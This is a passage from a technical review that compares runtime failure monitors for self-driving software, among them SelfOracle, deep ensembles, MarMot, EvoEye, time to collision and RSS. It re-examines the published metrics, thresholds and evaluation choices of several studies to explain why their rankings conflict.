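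### Unequal recordings and AUROC values below 0.5

Many of the rover's AUROC values are below 0.5, which means that safe laps tended to score higher than failures. On circuit 1 with changed surroundings, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.174 and dropout had 0.020. This is partly because of how Ayerdi and colleagues count alarms. They count each recording once, whatever its length, and a single frame above the threshold is enough for an alarm. Safe laps of circuit 1 average about 363 frames, while the recordings with changed surroundings average about 138, so the safe laps have more chances to trigger an alarm.

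*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (Gim and Min, 2023) gives a formula for this effect in a related scoring method, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if it contains at least one alarm. If a random score stays below the threshold with probability θ on each frame, the chance of at least one alarm in N frames is 1 − θ^N. With θ = 0.995, a random monitor would raise an alarm in 84% of the 363-frame laps but only 50% of the 138-frame failures.

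A similar calculation gives the AUROC of a monitor whose scores contain no information. Suppose each recording's score is its highest frame. When someone compares a failure recording of n frames with a safe one of m frames, the highest frame is equally likely to be any of the n + m. The failure recording therefore wins with probability n / (n + m). This is 0.5 only when the lengths are equal. (Neighbouring frames are alike, which reduces the number of independent chances but should affect both recordings similarly.)

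| Recordings | Average frames, failure / safe | AUROC from length alone | Mirroring | Ensemble | SelfOracle, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit 1, filters | 268 / 363 | 0.43 | 0.546 | 0.462 | 0.256 |
| Circuit 1, surroundings | 138 / 363 | 0.28 | 0.552 | 0.174 | 0.315 |
| Circuit 1, mutants | 445 / 363 | 0.55 | 1.000 | 0.715 | 0.393 |
| Circuit 2, filters | 249 / 238 | 0.51 | 0.776 | 0.848 | 0.522 |
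| Circuit 2, surroundings | 143 / 238 | 0.38 | 0.704 | 0.600 | 0.281 |
| Circuit 2, mutants | 223 / 238 | 0.48 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.311 |

Length can explain much of the pattern for changed surroundings on circuit 1. SelfOracle's four autoencoders had AUROCs between 0.26 and 0.38, close to the 0.28 expected from a monitor with no information. Mirroring's AUROC of 0.552 is well above that level, although a value near 0.5 would usually suggest guessing.

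The imbalance may be even larger for external anomalies, because their recordings begin with ordinary driving. AUPRC fell to zero when the warning was required before the anomaly began, which suggests that only the frames after that point were counted. For filters on circuit 1, there are about 70 such frames, and the expected AUROC falls to 70/433, or 0.16. All the published values for those recordings are higher.

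Recording length cannot explain the mutant results. On circuit 1, the mutant recordings are longer than the safe laps, so they had more chances to score high, yet three of the four autoencoders had AUROCs of 0.27 to 0.39. On circuit 2, the lengths are nearly equal, and all four AUROCs were between 0.15 and 0.33. The safe laps may have been harder to reconstruct because a complete lap includes the part of the circuit that the autoencoder reconstructs worst, while a mutant may leave the track before reaching it. The light in the laboratory may also have changed between sessions. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from the published averages.

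The same imbalance may affect the simulator figures. The safe recording has 16,542 frames, so its ten stretches could average as many as 1,650 frames each, while a stretch before a failure could be as short as 100. The published values are also inconsistent. The noise alteration caught 64% of mutant failures with no false alarms, which should give an AUROC of at least 0.64, but the paper reports 0.531.

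Cutting every drive into windows of equal length would remove the imbalance. So would counting false alarms per unit of time. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (2025), for example, reports false positives per day. On circuit 1, mirroring raised alarms in similar shares of the harmless recordings, 50% for filters and 53% for mutants, but the hourly rates differ because the filter recordings total less than nine minutes and the mutant recordings about 46. Counting one alarm per flagged recording, the rates are about 90 an hour for filters and 21 for mutants.

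## Why two studies of the same recordings rank the monitors differently

Grewal and colleagues found that an ensemble of ten networks caught 96% of failures on average and clearly outperformed SelfOracle. When Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot in the same simulator, their ensemble of ten caught only 26% of the failures in bad weather, compared with 100% for SelfOracle, and 22% of those caused by mutants, compared with 79%. Both teams monitored DAVE-2 and took their milder-weather and mutant drives from the ThirdEye study.

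Grewal and colleagues included the extreme-weather recordings, and Ayerdi and colleagues left them out. SelfOracle did better than the ensemble of ten on those recordings (an F3 of 0.92 against 0.87), so leaving them out should have helped Ayerdi and colleagues' ensemble. The choice of drives therefore cannot explain the conflicting rankings.

The 96% is also an average over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure, whereas the MarMot test counted an alarm at any time beforehand. The one-second results are the closest match. The table gives the percentage of failures caught on the shared kinds of recording:

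| Monitor and recordings | 2024 study, average of three warning times | 2024 study, one second ahead | MarMot test, any time before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10, milder weather | 92 | 100 | 26 |
| Ensemble of 10, mutants | 95 | 100 | 22 |
| SelfOracle, milder weather | 84 | 98 | 100 |
| SelfOracle, mutants | 57 | 82 | 79 |

For predictions one second ahead, SelfOracle's results in the two studies differ by at most three percentage points, while the ensemble's differ by more than 70. The rankings therefore conflict almost entirely because of the ensemble, and any explanation must account for why it did so much worse in the MarMot test while SelfOracle did about the same.

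### A stricter threshold in the MarMot test

Grewal and colleagues fitted a Gamma curve to scores from sunny driving and set the threshold at a high percentile of that curve. Ayerdi and colleagues set theirs 10% above the highest sunny score. SelfOracle's published Gamma curve allows a rough comparison of the two rules. Under the first rule, the threshold is 0.056 at the 95% level and 0.096 at 99.999%, the strictest level in Grewal and colleagues' 2024 study. Under the second, it would typically be about 0.097, which is 10% above the 0.088 expected as the highest of 10,000 independent scores from the same curve.

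On these figures, the MarMot rule is slightly stricter than a threshold that one sunny-weather score in 100,000 would exceed. Neighbouring frames are alike, so 10,000 frames contain fewer than 10,000 independent scores. But even with 1,000 independent scores, the threshold would be near the 99.99% level.

Outliers make the MarMot rule even stricter. If the networks' predictions differ unusually widely on one sunny bend, that bend alone sets the threshold for every later drive. Those few frames would barely change a Gamma curve fitted to thousands of scores.

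The ensemble also had a wider safety margin than SelfOracle. Ayerdi and colleagues scored the ensemble by the standard deviation of the steering angles, while Grewal and colleagues used the variance, which is its square. A threshold 10% above the highest standard deviation is 21% above the highest variance. SelfOracle's reconstruction error is already a squared quantity, so its margin on the squared scale was 10%.

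All of this lowers the ensemble's recall in the MarMot test. AUROC gives a rough idea of how much the threshold mattered, because it does not depend on one:

| Monitor | Recall, weather | AUROC, weather | Recall, mutants | AUROC, mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, variational | 100% | 0.900 | 79% | 0.884 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 26% | 0.732 | 22% | 0.419 |

In bad weather, the ensemble's recall was only 26%, but its scores were informative enough that a lower threshold would probably have caught many more failures. On the mutants, the ensemble did far worse than SelfOracle by either measure. The unequal lengths of the safe and failure stretches can push AUROC below 0.5, but SelfOracle reached 0.884 despite the same imbalance, so the ensemble's poor results on the mutants must have another cause.

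### Picking the best settings from the test results

Grewal and colleagues chose their thresholds after seeing the results, reporting each monitor at the confidence level where it did best. That level was 99.9% for the ensembles, 99% for dropout and SelfOracle, and 95% for ThirdEye. Choosing afterwards can only raise the published scores compared with choosing before any failures happen, as an engineer would have to.

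The team also tried more settings for the uncertainty methods. It selected the best three of 63 dropout settings and the best three of 30 ensembles by their AUROC on the test recordings. SelfOracle and ThirdEye each had one configuration, taken from earlier work.

Picking the best settings probably helped the ensembles little, because they performed well at all five confidence levels, and ensembles of 5, 10 and 50 networks scored almost the same. It helped dropout more, because dropout did worse at the stricter levels.

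### When an alarm counts as a warning

In the 2024 study, an alarm counted only if it came within a short window before the failure. In the MarMot test, it could come at any time since the drive began or since the car recovered from its last failure. The longer period makes it easier to catch a failure by chance.

This difference should have raised the ensemble's recall in the MarMot test, so it makes the conflict harder to explain, but it helps explain SelfOracle's results. In the 2024 study, SelfOracle's recall on the mutants fell from 82% one second ahead to 41% three seconds ahead. Many of its alarms evidently came late, and the MarMot test counted them in full.

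The MarMot test required at least 100 safe frames before a failure, which also excluded failures in quick succession. Those failures might have been the easiest to catch because the car was already in trouble. The effect on the ranking is unclear.

The two teams also treated brief spikes in the scores differently. In the 2024 study, one frame of strong disagreement could set off an alarm, while the MarMot test smoothed the scores over ten frames. Ayerdi and colleagues describe their filter as equivalent to SelfOracle's, but Stocco and colleagues weighted the frames equally.

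Smoothing probably hurt the ensemble more than SelfOracle. Fog makes many consecutive images hard to reconstruct, so SelfOracle's reconstruction error stays high, whereas the ensemble's networks may disagree only briefly as a bend comes into view, and smoothing flattens brief spikes. But it also flattens spikes in sunny driving, which lowers the threshold. Neither study reports the ensemble's scores both with and without smoothing, so the size of the effect is unknown.

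Choosing F1 or F3 does not change how the ensemble and SelfOracle rank in either study. Recalculated as F3, the results of the MarMot weather test are 0.28 for the ensemble and above 0.99 for SelfOracle. Recalculated as F1 from the average precision and recall, the 2024 results are 0.87 for the ensemble of ten and 0.68 for SelfOracle.

### Healthy ensembles and faulty ones

The most important difference between the studies on the mutant drives is which networks were in the ensemble. In the MarMot test, all ten members shared the fault the ensemble was supposed to reveal.

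Grewal and colleagues do not state explicitly which networks scored the mutants' drives, but their description suggests that unmutated networks did. A mutant that kept leaving the road would have failed the driving test that ensemble members had to pass, and the paper does not mention any ensembles of mutants.

If this reading is right, the 2024 study's test on mutants measured whether good networks disagree when a bad network has steered the car into trouble, while the MarMot test measured whether networks with the same fault disagree before it causes a failure. The MarMot test is closer to the problem a developer with an undetected fault would face. Shared faults would also explain the ensemble's low AUROC on the mutants, which the threshold cannot explain.

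They cannot explain the weather results, because both teams used healthy networks in those tests. But the networks may have differed in quality. Ayerdi and colleagues trained theirs with the ThirdEye study's scripts and don't report testing each member on the track. They also split the training and validation images differently for each member, which would make the members less alike. If one of the ten drove poorly, it would disagree with the others even in sunshine and raise the threshold.

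For bad weather, the most likely explanation is that the threshold was too high, and smoothing and weaker networks may have made the problem worse. For mutants, the most likely explanation is that the ensemble's members shared the fault. Both explanations are inferences. Scoring both sets of ensembles with both thresholds would test the first, and scoring the mutant drives with both healthy and faulty ensembles would test the second.

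### Were false alarms counted on the laps that set the threshold?

A monitor looks better than it is if researchers count false alarms on the same drives they used to set its threshold. They choose the threshold so that few scores from those drives exceed it, which almost guarantees a low count.

Grewal and colleagues describe one sunny lap for each of the three groups of recordings, which they used to set thresholds. They report counting false alarms on sunny drives but mention no other sunny drives for this purpose, which suggests that they used the same laps for both. This is consistent with the ensembles' precision of 100% in most of the milder-weather and mutant results.

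It does not fit the extreme-weather results. In those, the ensemble of ten had a precision of 42% and a recall of 100%, so it raised about 1.4 false alarms for every failure. Other monitors had a recall of 93%, which is only possible with at least 14 failures, so the ensemble must have raised at least 19 false alarms. Yet at the 99.9% level, only one sunny window in 1,000 should set off an alarm, and a lap of about three minutes has fewer than 200 one-second windows. Unless the Gamma curve fitted that lap very badly, the false alarms came from a different sunny lap or from the abnormal drives. The paper's descriptions conflict, so either is possible.

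In the MarMot test, Ayerdi and colleagues counted false alarms on a recording of 16,542 sunny images. They don't say where the simulator thresholds came from, but the thresholds cannot have come from that whole recording. A threshold 10% above a monitor's highest score on the recording would have produced no false alarms there, yet several monitors raised some. The thresholds may have come from the other training recording, in which the car drives round the track in the opposite direction.

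Another problem is that the recording was part of the training data for the ensemble and the autoencoders. Networks usually agree more closely on images they were trained on, and autoencoders reproduce those images more accurately. Both monitors' false alarm rates in the MarMot test may therefore be too low. None of this would change how many failures a monitor caught at its published threshold.

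### How a constant alarm would have scored

A monitor that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of 0.97 on the mutants in the MarMot test. In bad weather, with 65 failures and the same ten safe stretches, its precision would be 65/75, or 0.87, and its F1 would be 0.93.

Only one monitor in the test, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder, beat either figure, and it did so in bad weather. Recall minus the false positive rate is a more useful measure here. A constant alarm scores 1 − 1 = 0 and a perfect monitor scores 1, regardless of how many failures and safe stretches there are.

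| Monitor | F1, weather | F1, mutants | Recall minus false positive rate, weather | Recall minus false positive rate, mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant alarm | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| SelfOracle, variational | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MarMot, contrast | 0.28 | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.68 |
| MarMot, noise | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| MarMot, mirroring | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
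| Dropout, 16 runs | 0.28 | 0.63 | −0.03 | 0.26 |

These differences are less precise than they look, because one false alarm changes the result by 0.10. A monitor that falsely alarmed on 26% of safe stretches would still have a 5% chance of raising no alarms in ten of them. SelfOracle's lead over the ensemble is too large to be explained by this uncertainty, but MarMot's lead over SelfOracle on the mutants could be.

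Grewal and colleagues don't report how many safe windows they used, but their results give an upper limit on the base rate of unsafe windows. A monitor with 100% recall has its lowest possible precision when it also alarms on every safe window, and that precision equals the base rate. One second before failures in extreme weather, dropout with 64 runs had a recall of 100% and a precision of 19%, so the base rate there was at most 19%. A constant alarm could therefore have had an F3 of at most 1.9 / 2.71, or 0.70.

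A similar calculation works when recall is below 100%:

base rate / (1 − base rate) ≤ precision / ((1 − precision) × recall)

In milder weather, ThirdEye had a precision of 13% and a recall of 87% at one second. The right-hand side is 0.149 / 0.87, or 0.17, which limits the base rate to about 15%. On the mutants, its precision of 44% and recall of 99% give a limit of 44%. The table compares the resulting limits with the published F3 scores at one second:

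| Recordings | Highest possible base rate | Highest possible F3 for a constant alarm | Ensemble of 10 | SelfOracle | Dropout, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 19% | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Milder weather | 15% | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Mutants | 44% | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The limits assume that the team pooled the windows from all drives and scored every monitor on the same windows. The published F3 scores closely match those calculated from the published precision and recall, which is consistent with pooling but does not prove it. If the assumption holds, the ensemble beat a constant alarm on all three groups of recordings, and SelfOracle beat it in both kinds of weather. SelfOracle's score of 0.81 on the mutants and dropout's 0.69 in extreme weather are below the limits, but they could still be better than a constant alarm because the true base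 rates may be much lower.

Unequal base rates can also distort a comparison within a single study. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares SelfOracle with new monitors that use Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The results for each monitor include 196 failures, but they include 3,142 safe units for SelfOracle's variational autoencoder and 480 for the new monitors. The best new monitor has an F1 of 0.69, and SelfOracle has 0.44.

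Most of that gap comes from the difference in the number of safe units. With 480 safe units and the same false positive rate, SelfOracle's F1 would be 0.65. With 3,142 safe units, the new monitor's F1 would be 0.35, below SelfOracle's. The new monitor catches more failures (72% against 55%) but also has a higher false positive rate (15% against 6%), so which monitor has the better F1 depends on how common failures are.

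### ThirdEye and SelfOracle changed places too

The 2022 and 2024 studies also rank ThirdEye and SelfOracle in opposite order. In the 2022 study, by Stocco and colleagues, ThirdEye had an average F3 of 0.85 and SelfOracle 0.57. In the 2024 study, ThirdEye had 0.66 and SelfOracle 0.75.

The ranking changed only in bad weather. On the mutants, ThirdEye was ahead in both studies, by 0.96 to 0.69 in 2022 and by 0.84 to 0.57 in 2024. In the milder weather, SelfOracle's false alarms per failure fell from about 3.3 to 1.1, while ThirdEye's rose from 1.9 to 5.5, as calculated from the published precision and recall.

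A stricter threshold probably explains SelfOracle's improvement. The 2022 study used the 95% level for both monitors, but Grewal and colleagues reported SelfOracle at 99%. That change should cut false alarms in sunshine to about a fifth of their number at 95%. SelfOracle's recall in the milder weather fell from 98% to 84%, as expected with a higher threshold.

ThirdEye's decline is harder to explain, because its threshold stayed at the 95% level. Grewal and colleagues attribute the changed results to their new window lengths, which they matched to each recording's frame rate. They also counted 265 failures instead of 349. If failures fell by the same share in every group, the lower count alone would raise false alarms per failure by about a third, but ThirdEye's nearly tripled. Window length could account for the rest, since shorter windows divide the same sunny lap into more units, each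 of which can trigger a false alarm. Neither paper gives enough detail to confirm this.

### Which rankings hold up

The 2024 ranking of ensembles above SelfOracle holds for milder weather. Ensembles of every reported size had higher recall and precision than SelfOracle, so the ranking does not depend on the choice of F-score. But the ranking applies to networks that had passed a driving test. The MarMot weather result shows that an ensemble with a poorly placed threshold can miss most failures.

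On mutants, how the ensemble compares with SelfOracle depends on whether its members share the driving network's fault. The evidence suggests that a healthy ensemble does better than SelfOracle, and that SelfOracle does better than an ensemble with the fault. The second ranking comes from one simulator test and may not hold elsewhere, because on the rover the faulty ensembles caught more mutant failures than any of SelfOracle's autoencoders.

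SelfOracle's strong performance in simulated bad weather is among the best-supported results, since two teams found it using different thresholds and scoring rules. Its weakness on mutants is mainly that its alarms come late. In both studies it catches about 80% of the mutants' failures if late alarms count, but in the 2024 study it misses most of them when the alarm must come three seconds before the failure.

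The near tie between dropout and SelfOracle in the 2024 study depends on the F3 score. If we calculate F1 from their average precision and recall instead, dropout gets 0.53 and SelfOracle gets 0.68, because dropout raised many more false alarms. Dropout was better on the mutants by either score, though the networks used to compute its uncertainty were probably healthy too.

### Why the speed results conflict

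The studies also differ on which monitor is faster. In Grewal and colleagues' study, an ensemble of ten took less than 5 milliseconds per image and SelfOracle took 12.8. On the rover, the ensemble took slightly over 100 milliseconds, while SelfOracle's simple autoencoder took 11.

The hardware accounts for much of this. The 2024 team ran the ensemble's networks in parallel on a desktop processor with eight cores and 16 threads. The rover used a small onboard computer and TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for small devices.

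Dividing the times by the number of network runs makes the results look more consistent. On the desktop, an ensemble of 50 took about 0.35 milliseconds per network, and dropout with 32 runs took about 0.43 milliseconds per run. On the rover, the ensemble took a little over 10 milliseconds per network, and dropout took 11 milliseconds per run. In both studies, the time an uncertainty estimate takes therefore depends mainly on how many times a network has to run.

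The two studies' real disagreement is about SelfOracle's speed. A simple autoencoder took 11 milliseconds on the rover's small computer, slightly less than a variational autoencoder took on a much more powerful desktop. The difference in type may explain part of this, but the desktop figure probably also includes a lot of software overhead, as SelfOracle's heavy memory use there suggests.

An ensemble's speed also depends on whether the processor has spare capacity. The rover's ensemble used only 40% to 45% of the processor, which suggests that its networks ran mostly one after another and that running more of them in parallel could speed it up. A car whose driving software already keeps every core busy would gain little from the extra parallelism.

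## Monitoring a complete driving stack: learned risk, reconstruction error and time to collision

Unlike DAVE-2, Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo divides the work among separate modules. Perception detects the vehicles and people nearby, prediction estimates where they will move, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The modules send each other messages, which a monitor can intercept without changing the modules' code. *REDriver* (2024) uses this design to enforce driving rules.

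A complete driving stack can crash even when no image looks unusual. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened to Apollo in simulation. When another vehicle encroached on Apollo's lane, the planner responded with a sharp swerve. The control module followed it with a wobble that grew until the car drifted out of its lane and hit a wall, pole or bench. The perception module also contributed, because it often failed to detect these objects in advance. Errors can also pass from one module to another. *MoDitector* evaluates Apollo-style prediction modules against what perception reported, because a wrong position from perception leads to a wrong forecast even if the prediction module works well.

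Some errors by learned components do no harm. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it. They argue that a monitor therefore needs information about the driving situation as well as the component's outputs.

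### How EvoEye predicts a collision

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor on Apollo's own messages. It uses the positions and speeds of detected obstacles, their predicted paths, Apollo's planned path and its control commands. A small network converts each kind of message into a fixed-length list of numbers. Because the number of obstacles varies, the network processes each one in the same way and combines the results in a weighted average with learned weights.

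EvoEye then merges the four lists into one description of the frame, joins the descriptions of the last five frames in order, and calculates a risk score between 0 and 1. Apollo's messages are sampled 20 times a second, so five frames span a fifth of a second. EvoEye did better with five frames than with one, three or seven. It has about 25,000 parameters and takes 2.5 milliseconds to calculate each score on an ordinary processor.

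The training labels come from the simulator. A frame is unsafe if a collision follows within three seconds:

label = 1 if 0 < time of collision − time of frame ≤ 3 seconds, otherwise 0

This makes a near miss safe, along with a frame 3.1 seconds before a crash.

Cheng and colleagues ran Apollo in CARLA with its full perception module, so its messages contained realistic mistakes. In the highway scenarios, six other vehicles overtook, cut in and braked suddenly. In the intersection scenarios, which had no protected turns, five vehicles turned or crossed in front of the car. The team randomly varied the vehicles' speeds and timing, as well as their positions in the highway scenarios. In the training sets, 36 of 107 highway drives and 137 of 177 intersection drives ended in a collision. The test sets had 25 collisions in 75 highway drives and 99 in 132 intersection drives.

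### Two traffic rules and an autoencoder

The team compared EvoEye with three other monitors. One used time to collision (TTC), which Hayward introduced in 1972 and which is still the most used measure of how critical a traffic situation is, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). It is the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept moving as a simple model predicts. For a car closing on the one ahead at constant speed:

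TTC = gap / (speed of rear car − speed of front car)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind another travelling at 10 metres per second, has a time to collision (TTC) of three seconds. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the TTC is infinite, however small the gap.

In *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues consider TTC reliable when one car follows another but much weaker at intersections. Simple versions treat each vehicle as a point, and two points rarely reach the same spot at the same instant. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, both at 10 metres per second, with their centres 20 and 22 metres away. Their centres arrive 0.2 seconds apart, so the TTC is infinite even though the cars are long and wide enough to collide.

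Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would flag some situations in which TTC is infinite. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye to put common-sense rules, such as not hitting someone from behind, into mathematical form. The rear car must keep enough distance to stop even if the front car brakes hard and the rear car accelerates until it reacts:

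safe distance = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking the rear car can be relied on to apply, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. A negative result counts as zero. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the reaction time is half a second, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. A gap of 30 metres is therefore unsafe, although the TTC is infinite.

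Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the sideways distance is unsafe too, so a car driving steadily in the next lane raises no alarm. How cautious the rule is depends on the assumed braking values. If B were unlimited, the last term would vanish and the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the braking values.

The third monitor was an autoencoder based on the idea behind SelfOracle. It was trained to reconstruct the same kinds of Apollo module messages that EvoEye used, but only on frames without collisions. Its score was the reconstruction error.

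### Results frame by frame

Cheng and colleagues set each threshold on separate validation drives, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%, and kept it unchanged for the test. The table shows results for single frames, using EvoEye before it gathered any extra training drives. Precision, recall and F1 are percentages. The last row, for a constant alarm, is calculated from the share of frames labelled unsafe.

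| Monitor | Highway: precision / recall / F1 | Highway AUROC | Intersection: precision / recall / F1 | Intersection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoEye | 21.7 / 48.9 / 30.1 | 0.774 | 71.1 / 64.8 / 67.8 | 0.918 |
| Autoencoder | 5.7 / 11.1 / 7.5 | 0.579 | 32.6 / 23.4 / 27.2 | 0.714 |
| TTC | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.558 | 51.3 / 35.0 / 41.6 | 0.857 |
| RSS | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.599 | 40.5 / 2.0 / 3.7 | 0.506 |
| Constant alarm | 3.8 / 100 / 7.4 | 0.5 | 15.3 / 100 / 26.5 | 0.5 |

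EvoEye was clearly the best on every measure except recall, where a constant alarm scored higher. Its frame recall was 48.9%, but it could have warned of more than half of the collisions, because dozens of unsafe frames precede each collision and a monitor needs to raise only one alarm in good time. The autoencoder's F1 was barely above that of a constant alarm in both settings.

The thresholds did not carry over exactly. The published precision and recall imply that EvoEye's false positive rate was about 7% on the highway and 5% at the intersection, compared with about 7% and 9% for the autoencoder. So EvoEye's higher recall did not come from raising more false alarms.

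The results for the two traffic rules are harder to trust. TTC did worst on the highway, although the drives there included sudden braking by the car ahead, the situation it suits best. It did much better at the intersection, where Westhofen and colleagues would expect it to struggle. The RSS result is stranger, because RSS flagged none of the unsafe frames on the highway. By definition, two cars can collide only if the distance between them is already unsafe, so RSS should flag at least the last moment before every collision between vehicles. Perception may have put the other vehicles in the wrong place, or the team may have implemented only part of RSS. The paper doesn't give the motion model used for TTC or the parameters used for RSS.

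### Why scores for whole drives mislead

The team also scored whole drives. A drive that ended in a collision counted as detected if the monitor raised an alarm on any frame, even one long before the three-second window. At the intersection, TTC raised an alarm in all 132 drives, including the 33 that ended safely. This gave it a recall of 100%, and its precision of 75% was simply the share of drives that ended in a collision (99 of 132).

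The published percentages can be turned back into counts for the other monitors:

| Monitor and target false positive rate | Highway collisions detected (of 25) | Safe highway drives with an alarm (of 50) | Highway F1 | Intersection collisions detected (of 99) | Safe intersection drives with an alarm (of 33) | Intersection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoEye, 5% | 25 | 42 | 54.3 | 98 | 26 | 87.9 |
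| EvoEye, 1% | 21 | 30 | 55.3 | 64 | 4 | 76.6 |
| Autoencoder, 5% | 24 | 50 | 48.5 | 82 | 32 | 77.0 |
| RSS, 5% | 3 | 7 | 17.1 | 32 | 8 | 46.0 |
| Constant alarm | 25 | 50 | 50.0 | 99 | 33 | 85.7 |

EvoEye detected every highway collision, but it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 harmless drives. The highway drives averaged about 22 seconds, or more than 400 frames, any of which could set off an alarm. The autoencoder raised an alarm in all 50 harmless drives and still missed a collision, so it did worse than an alarm that is always on.

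Choosing a threshold by F1 also leads to the wrong choice. At the intersection, the stricter version of EvoEye detected 64 of 99 collisions and raised false alarms in only 4 of 33 safe drives. It is the most useful monitor in the table, but its F1 is nine points lower than that of a monitor that always raises an alarm.

EvoEye did better at the intersection when an alarm required three consecutive frames above the threshold. With the 5% target, the number of safe drives with an alarm fell from 26 to 18, though detected collisions also fell from 98 to 91. On the highway the rule made little difference, with alarms in 39 safe drives instead of 42.

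### Warning times

EvoEye's median warning time was 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the intersection. Time to collision (TTC) gave only 1.1 seconds at the intersection, less than the about 1.7 seconds a car needs to stop when braking hard from 30 miles per hour. The autoencoder gave 3.7 seconds there but missed 17 collisions.

The highway figure is longer than the three-second window in which a frame counts as unsafe, so more than half of EvoEye's highway warnings came on frames labelled safe. Each of these warnings counts as a mistake in the frame results but as a success in the whole-drive results. Some may be real early warnings, because a dangerous cut-in can begin more than three seconds before the crash. But a monitor that raises an alarm in 84% of harmless drives will also raise many early alarms by chance in drives that end in a crash.

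### Choosing new training drives from past errors

EvoEye's name refers to a second stage, in which the monitor's own errors guide the search for more training data. After each simulated drive, the software calculates the average gap between the monitor's score and the correct label:

error of a drive = average of |score − label| over its frames

To create a new drive, it picks an old one at random and looks at the errors of drives with similar settings. If those errors are large or vary a lot, it will probably choose new settings close to the old ones. Otherwise, it will probably sample from the whole range of settings. After every 20 new drives, it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors.

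Using the average may lead the search to give more weight to false alarms than to missed collisions. If the monitor misses a collision completely, only the 60 or so frames before the crash are wrong, about 15% of a 400-frame drive, whereas a constant false alarm in a harmless drive makes every frame wrong.

Six hours of this search still raised frame recall from 48.9% to 56.4% on the highway and from 64.8% to 75.0% at the intersection. Precision rose on the highway and fell slightly at the intersection. Six hours of randomly chosen drives raised recall to 69.5% at the intersection but lowered it to 42.6% on the highway, so more data did not always help. AVFuzzer, a tool that searches for collisions, did no better than random choice on the highway and helped less than random choice at the intersection.

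The team also tested the monitors on the unsafe frames that the original EvoEye had missed. The retrained version caught 31.2% of them on the highway and 47.9% at the intersection. The original caught none of these frames by definition, so the useful comparison is with a version retrained on random drives, which caught 13.5% and 38.8%.

### How much of the lead comes from collision labels?

Unlike the autoencoder, EvoEye was trained on collisions, and these came from the same two scenarios as the test, with only the settings changed. The experiment therefore shows that examples of a particular kind of crash help a monitor predict more crashes of that kind. It does not show how EvoEye would cope with a danger missing from its training data, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Unfamiliar dangers like this are the main reason for using a monitor trained without failure labels.

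The labels seem to matter more than the range of messages. A version of EvoEye that used only perception messages had an F1 of 28.3% on the highway and 62.0% at the intersection, compared with 30.1% and 67.8% for the full version. The autoencoder used all four kinds of message but reached only 7.5% and 27.2%. The two networks also differ in design, so labels may not explain the whole gap. But most of EvoEye's performance evidently came from the list of nearby obstacles, which weakens the case that combining modules is the main reason for its success.

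Extra drives did little to improve the autoencoder. After the same kind of search, its F1 fell to 6.6% on the highway and rose to 28.7% at the intersection. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs enough capacity to learn from new data. A simpler explanation is that an autoencoder trained only on collision-free frames cannot learn from the collisions the search finds.

These results provide little evidence about the original SelfOracle, which reconstructs camera images rather than messages. A message listing eight cars may be harder to reconstruct than one listing two, whether or not any of them is a threat. The autoencoder also had little uneventful driving to learn from, since the scenarios were designed to be dangerous. The team did not test an ensemble, so EvoEye's lead cannot be compared with the ensembles' lead in the Udacity simulator. Building an ensemble would be harder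 for Apollo than for DAVE-2, because Apollo's planning and control modules use rules and optimisation as well as learned networks.

An earlier study by two of EvoEye's authors supports the advantage of labels in tests where the alarm could change what happened. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ADReFT*, trained a monitor on states shortly before collisions and let it adjust the throttle and brakes of two driving systems in CARLA. They then subtracted the share of safe drives that the intervention turned into crashes from the share of collisions it prevented:

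| Monitor | Roach (learned driving policy) | Pylot (separate modules) |
|---|---|---|
| ADReFT, trained on collisions | 85.0 | 76.0 |
| TTC rule | 55.0 | 40.5 |
| Detector of unfamiliar states | 49.0 | 30.0 |
| Random intervention | 20.5 | 14.0 |

The team attributes the detector's weak result to small disturbances in ordinary traffic, which cause most bad decisions, so the state before a crash need not look unfamiliar. However, the detector of unfamiliar states also always triggered emergency braking, while ADReFT learned how hard to brake. Both driving systems received perfect information about their surroundings, unlike Apollo in the EvoEye experiment.

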